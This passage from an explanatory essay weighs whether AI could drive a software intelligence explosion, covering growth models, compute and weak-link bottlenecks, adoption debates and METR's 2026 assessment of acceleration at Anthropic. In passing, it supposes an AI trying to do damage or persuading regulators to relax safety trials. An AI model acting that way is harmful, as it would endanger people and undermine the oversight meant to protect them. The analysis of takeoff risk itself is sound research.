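where E is research effort and a is a constant. (The letters have different meanings here from those in Luuk's model.) The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume a lower value, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

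While people do the research, software (S) can grow at a steady rate only if research effort (E) grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The two balance when S grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research, and it is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S. Putting this into the equation gives

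growth rate of S ∝ S<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

To see what this means in practice, set β to 1. With r = 1.2, the growth rate varies as S<sup>0.2</sup>. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With r = 0.7, the growth rate varies as S<sup>−0.3</sup>, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

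| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that S, if the curve is taken literally, becomes infinite after 3.9 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably nobody in the field believes this would happen. The usual claim is that growth could follow the curve closely for a while, over a very large range of capabilities, before something else stops it.

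### What r leaves open

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily quickly. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 4.3 years instead of 2.9. The change in pace depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is only their ratio.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because the switch to AI researchers might greatly increase research effort. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If the switch multiplies effort by only a hundred, with r = 0.7 and β = 1 as before, progress becomes 100<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 25, times as fast. A doubling that would have taken six months then takes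 about a week. Because r is below 1, each later doubling takes longer than the last, in this case by 23%. The first ten still take only about seven months in total and make software about a thousand times better. By the fifteenth, a doubling takes more than four months.

That burst requires the hundredfold increase to arrive all at once. If mediocre AI researchers come first, as Christiano expects, much of the increase will come in the years before full automation, and the final step will be smaller. The burst also requires a hundred times more labour to amount to a hundred times more research effort, which is doubtful if the laboratory has no more chips for experiments.

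The equation also leaves out how long each trip around the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can head towards infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more. In the r = 1.2 example, the sixth doubling takes only three months. If every doubling needed a new training run, the acceleration would stop there unless each run brought a bigger gain. Laboratories can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but it's unclear how far that can go.

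The shape of the curve is partly an assumption. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of S instead of a power of S, software would grow faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. Either kind of growth could take AI far beyond human ability in a short time, so the difference matters less for a fast takeoff than for the mathematics.

Finally, the equation treats better software only as an increase in the number of researchers, when it might also make each researcher better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model is therefore too optimistic if large numbers of weak AI researchers can't replace a good one, and too pessimistic if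 AI researchers become better than any human, because it leaves out ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have had.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives r = 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both software and effort triple each year, which gives r = 1.

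Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Tom Davidson co-wrote two of them, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at language models and computer vision.

| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | – | 1–4 |
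| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency, staff and chips | About 1 | – |

Most of the central estimates are at or above 1, but most of the ranges also include values well below it. Chan and colleagues think values like Ho and Whitfill's point to radical acceleration. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

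The estimates are much less certain than they look in a table of decimals. Cunningham and colleagues list figures for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold for the early training of small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a finished model. If effort triples every year, the first figure implies an r of about 0.4 and the second an r of 2.1. So people who disagree about which figure to use are also disagreeing about whether a runaway is possible at all, even if they think the dispute is only about how to measure algorithms.

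Tadepalli shows how much the outcome depends on this one number. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations, with each input drawn at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges only span the published evidence. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

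Another problem with using history is that the stock of AI chips was growing, whereas in a software intelligence explosion it stays the same. The world's stock grew about 3.3-fold a year while laboratories were hiring, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to extra researchers must have come from the extra chips. If research effort had grown as fast as the chips, Tadepalli's r would be 0.77 instead of 1.07.

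Some sceptics point out that AI research keeps getting more expensive. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. But every version of the growth model already assumes this, since β is above zero. When effort and software both triple every year, for example, r is 1 even though each further step takes more effort than the last. Rising costs count against a runaway only if they rise faster than better AI can offset.

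### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and only about 10% on final training runs. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times more researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

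How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Researchers might think harder about which experiment to run, find ways to run it at a smaller scale, or learn more from the results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it gets larger the more easily one can replace the other. Suppose labour and chips start out equally important, and labour then grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same:

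| How easily labour replaces chips | σ | Gain in research effort | What happens to a fully automated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2 | 266-fold | Eventually speeds up if r is above 1 |
| Moderately | 1 | 32-fold | Speeds up only if r is above 2 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2-fold | Eventually slows down, whatever r is |
| Not at all | 0 | None | Slows down, whatever r is |

In the moderate case, effort grows only with the square root of labour, so the growth rate of S varies as S<sup>λ/2−β</sup>, and progress accelerates only if λ is more than twice β. When labour is a poor substitute for chips, effort can never exceed twice its starting level, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress then eventually slows even if r is 4. The value of σ can therefore matter more than any estimate of r in the previous table.

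Nobody has a good estimate of how easily computing can substitute for labour in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from differences in the relative prices of the two. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible. A trick that helps a small model may not help a model thousands of times larger, which is a reason to think that experiments do have to grow. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and a large AI workforce could work on improving these extrapolations. Cunningham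 and colleagues suggest that laboratories settle the question by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, by asking managers what they could do with twice as much of each.

Chips might also limit what the finished algorithms can do. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm helps only if a laboratory has enough computing power to use it. Software progress on a fixed number of chips would then stop raising capabilities at some point, even if the AI researchers kept making discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to growing amounts of computing because that was what their employers were paying for. Researchers might look for different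 algorithms if the number of chips stopped growing.

A laboratory can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips and run more experiments. This second feedback loop makes acceleration easier to sustain, but it is slower because it depends on hardware, so it strengthens the case for a takeoff over several years more than for one over several months.

### Weak links

Chips are one example of a more general obstacle. Research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a problem, writing code, finding out why a training run failed and deciding whether a result is real. If all of these are necessary, speeding up only some soon leaves the rest as the bottleneck. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make this "weak links" argument about AI's effect on the whole economy. Even if the automated tasks produced unlimited output, the tasks that people still do would limit total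 output.

If AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and at no cost, all the human researchers can move to the other 10%, and research goes ten times as fast. Making the AI better at its 90% adds nothing. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, research can go at most 100 times as fast. These limits assume that no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the two limits rise to 100 and 10,000 times.

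So the weakest link slows research down at any given time, but that link changes, and the limit rises each time AI takes over another task. Tadepalli applies a model very like Jones and Tonetti's to AI research and finds that an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every task. This has two requirements. AI has to become efficient enough at the tasks it can do, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. If it does only the first, people become the bottleneck, and if it does only the second, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour ever more thinly over a growing list of tasks.

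To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that it had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the work in AI research is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as the 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to extra computing. This gives a second version of r, for automation, of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The r for efficiency was lower than the r for automation in 80% of the simulations, so on these estimates weak links among research tasks are probably not the main obstacle to an explosion.

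That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that AI can do any task below a certain length and none above it. A ten-minute judgment about which of two projects should get the lab's chips may be harder to automate than a week of programming. If a few short tasks like this remain unautomated for years, they could hold back research even as the time horizon keeps doubling. Tadepalli also leaves the computing needed for experiments out of the model, so the 49% figure applies only if the compute bottleneck doesn't matter.

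Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder possibility, in which AI speeds up some parts of AI development and then runs out of things to improve. A laboratory might ask it to rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips, where a faster program is easy to recognise. But if that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Designing a new kind of model has no obvious limit, but testing one is expensive. AI progress could then go through a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of a runaway, until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

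They also distinguish faster progress in narrow abilities from faster progress in broad ones. AI systems might become extremely good at programming, mathematics and optimising other AI systems, where a computer can check the answers, without improving nearly as quickly at messier work. That would still be an explosion, but it would fall short of the fast takeoff Good had in mind.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

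The best-known recent case against a runaway comes from Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in the price of solar power. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

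Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, summarised the rest of Naam's case in November. Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that each increase in capability speeds research up by less than the one before, and that accelerating would take exponentially more computing and money. In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, though Smith notes that METR has since attributed most of an acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

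Naam credits the model behind his chart of the loop's strength to the Elasticity Institute. Cunningham and all his co-authors belong to the institute, so their calculation is a good way to test the figure. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If returns to research are 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if every extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, because each point then adds enough effort to gain the next.

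The authors then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, making the loop less than twice as strong would be enough for it to run away, but the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

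A gap of five to ten times requires more pessimistic inputs, but not unreasonable ones. The calculation above treats a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort, although chips are part of research effort too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% a point, which makes the loop about five times too weak. If researchers are only twice as productive, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop is about eleven times too weak.

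Naam's range is therefore plausible for the loop as it stood in 2026, provided that AI gives researchers only modest help, chips account for most of research effort, returns to research are near 1, and the average gain over the past 16 points is a fair guide to the next one. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, for instance, returns to research are about 2.1 and each point has to raise effort by only about 7%. The figures that made the loop five times too weak before would then make it about two and a half times too weak. With Cunningham and colleagues' own figure of 9%, the loop would already be strong enough.

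The average over the past is the weakest of the four assumptions, because the weak-links argument gives a reason to expect the loop to get stronger. In the earlier example, where people move to the tasks AI hasn't taken over, automating the first 10% of tasks speeds up research by only 11%. Going from 80% to 90% automates the same number of tasks but doubles the speed of research. Someone who measured the loop early on would find it very weak whether or not it later became strong enough to run away, so a weak loop during partial automation is only slight evidence about full automation. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a separate note on the paper, METR (2026) says that the evidence for an acceleration that dies out isn't overwhelming, and that it can't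 rule out a long and rapid one.

This reply works much better against some weak links than others. A better AI may learn to do a task that AI can't yet do, but automating the last human task won't remove a shortage of chips. Most of the fivefold gap in the calculation comes from assuming that labour is only a third of research effort, and full automation wouldn't change that share as long as σ stayed at 1. So someone who agrees with Naam about today's loop still has to decide whether experiments or people are limiting it.

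Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks that human researchers limit the speed of AI research and that AI will soon replace them. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a computer can check and rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI systems lacked basic abilities to learn on the job.

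The comparison is good evidence that AI can go from useless to excellent at a kind of research within a few years, so extrapolating from how little AI helped in 2025 is risky. It's weaker evidence about the speed of the whole loop, because testing whether a new training method works for the largest models may mean training one, which takes far more computing than checking a proof.

Naam (2026), in the follow-up essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that large groups of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. In the growth model, this is a claim that λ is low. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast. The historical estimates of r already include some of this effect, because human researchers duplicate each other's work too, so subtracting it again in full would be a mistake. But a million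 copies of one model may think more alike than a few thousand people do, and so waste more of their effort than the estimates allow for. If better software instead makes each AI researcher faster or more skilful, duplication is less of a problem, and we can learn little about what λ would be from the record of human hiring.

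## Would the world outside the laboratory slow things down?

Even if a laboratory automated its research and its models improved very quickly, most people's lives would change only once those models reached hospitals, factories and offices. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect that to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They also reject fast takeoff, but they say their argument for slow impact would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

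### From invention to reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or company to use a product. Organisations then spend a longer period rearranging their work around it. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. The invention is the large language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Eventually software might become so cheap to write that everybody has custom programs.

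The later stages are usually slower. When electricity came to factories, those that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after factory owners had given each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. A better motor would hardly have shortened the wait, because most of the delay came from rebuilding factories and learning how to run them.

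Safety rules add to the delay where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. Developers also have to learn from real use, which can't always be sped up. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy.

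### The sepsis tool

Their best-known example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes medical records software, added a model to its software to warn doctors early. The model looked accurate in internal tests but did much worse when University of Michigan researchers checked it in their own hospital. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who didn't. It caught only 7% of the sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, for whom a warning would have been most useful.

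Epic objected that the researchers hadn't calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. That may be fair, but a tool that needs recalibrating at every hospital will spread more slowly.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that suggests what went wrong. When the researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model was no better than a coin toss. It may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A developer testing a model on old records could easily miss this, because the records include what the doctors did.

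The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI can do well in tests and badly in use, and that people may need real use to discover this. It gives much less support to their argument that caution delays adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool when the Michigan researchers tested it, even though nobody had yet published an independent validation.

Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 examples of machine learning being used to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and they found none that used transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models.

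### Doctors and lawyers who didn't wait

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, argues that they look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a developer, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types in the question. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

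These figures show that adoption can bypass institutions, even in risky fields, but not how much the doctors and lawyers relied on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this problem about AI use in general. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The study that reported those figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or 25% for each hour of use. The AI Futures Project answers that hours can mislead, because an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Hours are a poor measure of influence over decisions, but total output depends much more on how many hours of work AI improves.

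Hospitals have also adopted AI faster than the sepsis story suggests. *The deployment has already happened*, a blog post about hospital AI in 2026, reports that the CommonSpirit Health chain runs about 250 AI tools across more than 150 hospitals. It puts their value at over $100 million a year, or about $670,000 a hospital, which is a substantial sum but a small part of what a hospital spends. Kaiser Permanente, another large provider, uses AI to write up doctors' conversations with patients in forty hospitals. A mistake in those notes can do harm, but a doctor can correct it, so this use is easier to approve than letting AI choose the treatment.

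The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so no law of nature requires self-driving cars to take two decades. The group expects AI to need less and less data as it improves. A reader replied under the post that teenagers may not be learning from scratch, since evolution may have given them many of the necessary abilities.

Even if AI learned as quickly as a teenager, someone would still have to show that it was safe. Americans have roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance, however quickly the cars had learned to drive. A regulator could approve the cars sooner by accepting simulations or records of minor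 crashes instead, but better AI would shorten the wait only if it led regulators to accept such evidence.

### Use, profits and output in 2026

By late 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, but its effect on the economy was still modest. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and use at work is rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

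In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that accompanied it. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to US output. These gains come from building AI and from people feeling richer, so they would exist even if nobody had yet found a good use for the models. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

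All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the AI Futures Project's talk of the fastest-spreading technology ever. But the surveys are crude. They count a business as a user whether one employee uses AI or the whole business has been rebuilt around it, and McKinsey's 37% could stay flat while the effect on those companies' profits grew. The surveys also don't settle how soon society will change. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that social effects are hard to predict from the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 was "eerily accurate" about the technology, but that he has conceded it was wrong about the social effects.

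The figures are even weaker evidence about whether a takeoff inside a laboratory would be fast. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to automate their own research first, so it too would predict a fairly ordinary economy until shortly before the jump. The figures are harder to reconcile with Christiano's version of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. If superintelligence is coming by 2030, as Patel expects, companies would have to adopt AI much faster for the four-year doubling to happen first. Slow adoption could therefore make a takeoff more sudden for everyone outside the laboratories, because they would see little warning in the economy.

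### The laboratory as its own customer

AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or car regulators. The AI Futures Project argues that these companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and can put a new model to work on research at once. This is its best reply to the normal-technology argument, since delays in the wider economy give no reason to expect delays inside AI companies.

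Narayanan answered in a September 2026 note that handing tasks to AI is still several steps away from an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much better off their users are. Narayanan expects people to keep the work between well-defined tasks, even when AI can do every task anyone can specify. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed. AI could make this worse by leading everyone to similar ideas.

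The software example is useful evidence because adoption there is nearly complete, so slow adoption can't explain the modest results. But a software company gains from faster coding only if its customers want what it makes, whereas an AI laboratory that finds a better training method can use it to build its own next model. Narayanan's point about the work between tasks is a version of the weak-links argument, which concerns what happens inside the laboratory. If AI learned to do that work too, the slowness of the outside world wouldn't hold the research back. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could be where his framework stops applying. He still doubts that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

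His reason is that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could get round some of them, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but concedes that factories and robots will present more barriers. How far this works depends on the limit. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years even if an AI designed the drug, but a very persuasive AI might help convince a regulator that six months is enough.

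### Does an explosion matter as much as people think?

Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He now doubts that this is the right discussion.

That doubt is reasonable. Suppose a certain level of AI would let a small group design a dangerous virus. A laboratory might reach that level in one year through an intelligence explosion or in five through ordinary progress, and people would need defences either way. They can't decide which defences to build or who should have access to the model by arguing about returns to research.

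But those four extra years could matter a great deal, even on the normal-technology view, because society needs time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for a society much more resilient to shocks and for serious reform of institutions. They think that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI can transform society. If so, it also limits how quickly society can build its defences. A person or an AI trying to do damage may face far fewer of these delays, because breaking into a computer network doesn't require the owner to adopt anything.

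In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three claims that often get mixed up: that AI research will be automated, that superintelligence will arrive rapidly, and that the world will be radically transformed soon afterwards. Slow adoption is mainly a reason to doubt the third. With slow adoption, a capabilities takeoff lasting months could plausibly lead to an impact takeoff lasting years or decades, at least for changes that need people's cooperation.

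Slow adoption can also reduce the laboratory's funding. If customers don't pay enough, investors may stop funding new chips, which would hold back a takeoff that needs several years of hardware growth. But a software loop that ran for a few months on chips the laboratory already owned could finish before disappointing sales had any effect.

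## What have the measurements of 2025 and 2026 shown?

A software loop could run for months before the rest of the world noticed, so researchers have tried to measure whether one has started. They measure labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI help, and the pace of progress, which is how fast the models improve. Uplift can be large while the pace barely changes. For example, researchers might write their code in an hour instead of a day but still wait a week for the experiment to finish.

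### Programmers and their tools

Early trials of whether AI makes workers more productive gave sceptics of a fast takeoff some support. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools slowed the developers down by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

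METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part tended to leave out the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) therefore considers the new estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models probably speed developers up.

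The 2025 result is a good reason not to assume that a popular tool is useful, but it is very little evidence about the models of late 2026. In the second trial, some people turned down paid work rather than give up the tools. This is weak evidence that the tools had improved, since people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down, though they might if it makes the work more pleasant.

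Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers get done. As a rough illustration, if code contributes a third of a researcher's output, and coding and other work can partly replace each other (σ = 1), eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two.

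Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people moved to the remaining work, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast under the weak-links model. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

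Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic cited one in February 2026 when it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that its questions were too coarse. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

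### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR's researchers spent a little over eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

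METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace wouldn't be surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

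Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The unreleased internal models continue along a steeper line, which makes a one-off jump less likely. METR obtained the internal models' benchmark scores but neither asked for nor received access to try the models.

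The confidence interval makes the result look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

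Benchmarks also measure only some of what researchers do. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's tests. Models could therefore start gaining benchmark points twice as fast without becoming useful for messy research twice as fast.

METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a list of what had sped up one laboratory would be very useful to its rivals. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR did disclose that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had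 reviewed this person's work.

The assessment is still considerably better evidence than the index alone. People who had seen the hidden data could have said that it contradicted the index, but most of them settled on a figure close to the index's. A reader who trusts METR can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress had sped up by October 2026, but much less confident that it had sped up by a factor of two.

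### How much of it was AI?

The cause of the acceleration matters more to the takeoff debate than its exact size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is hard to judge, and the people interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

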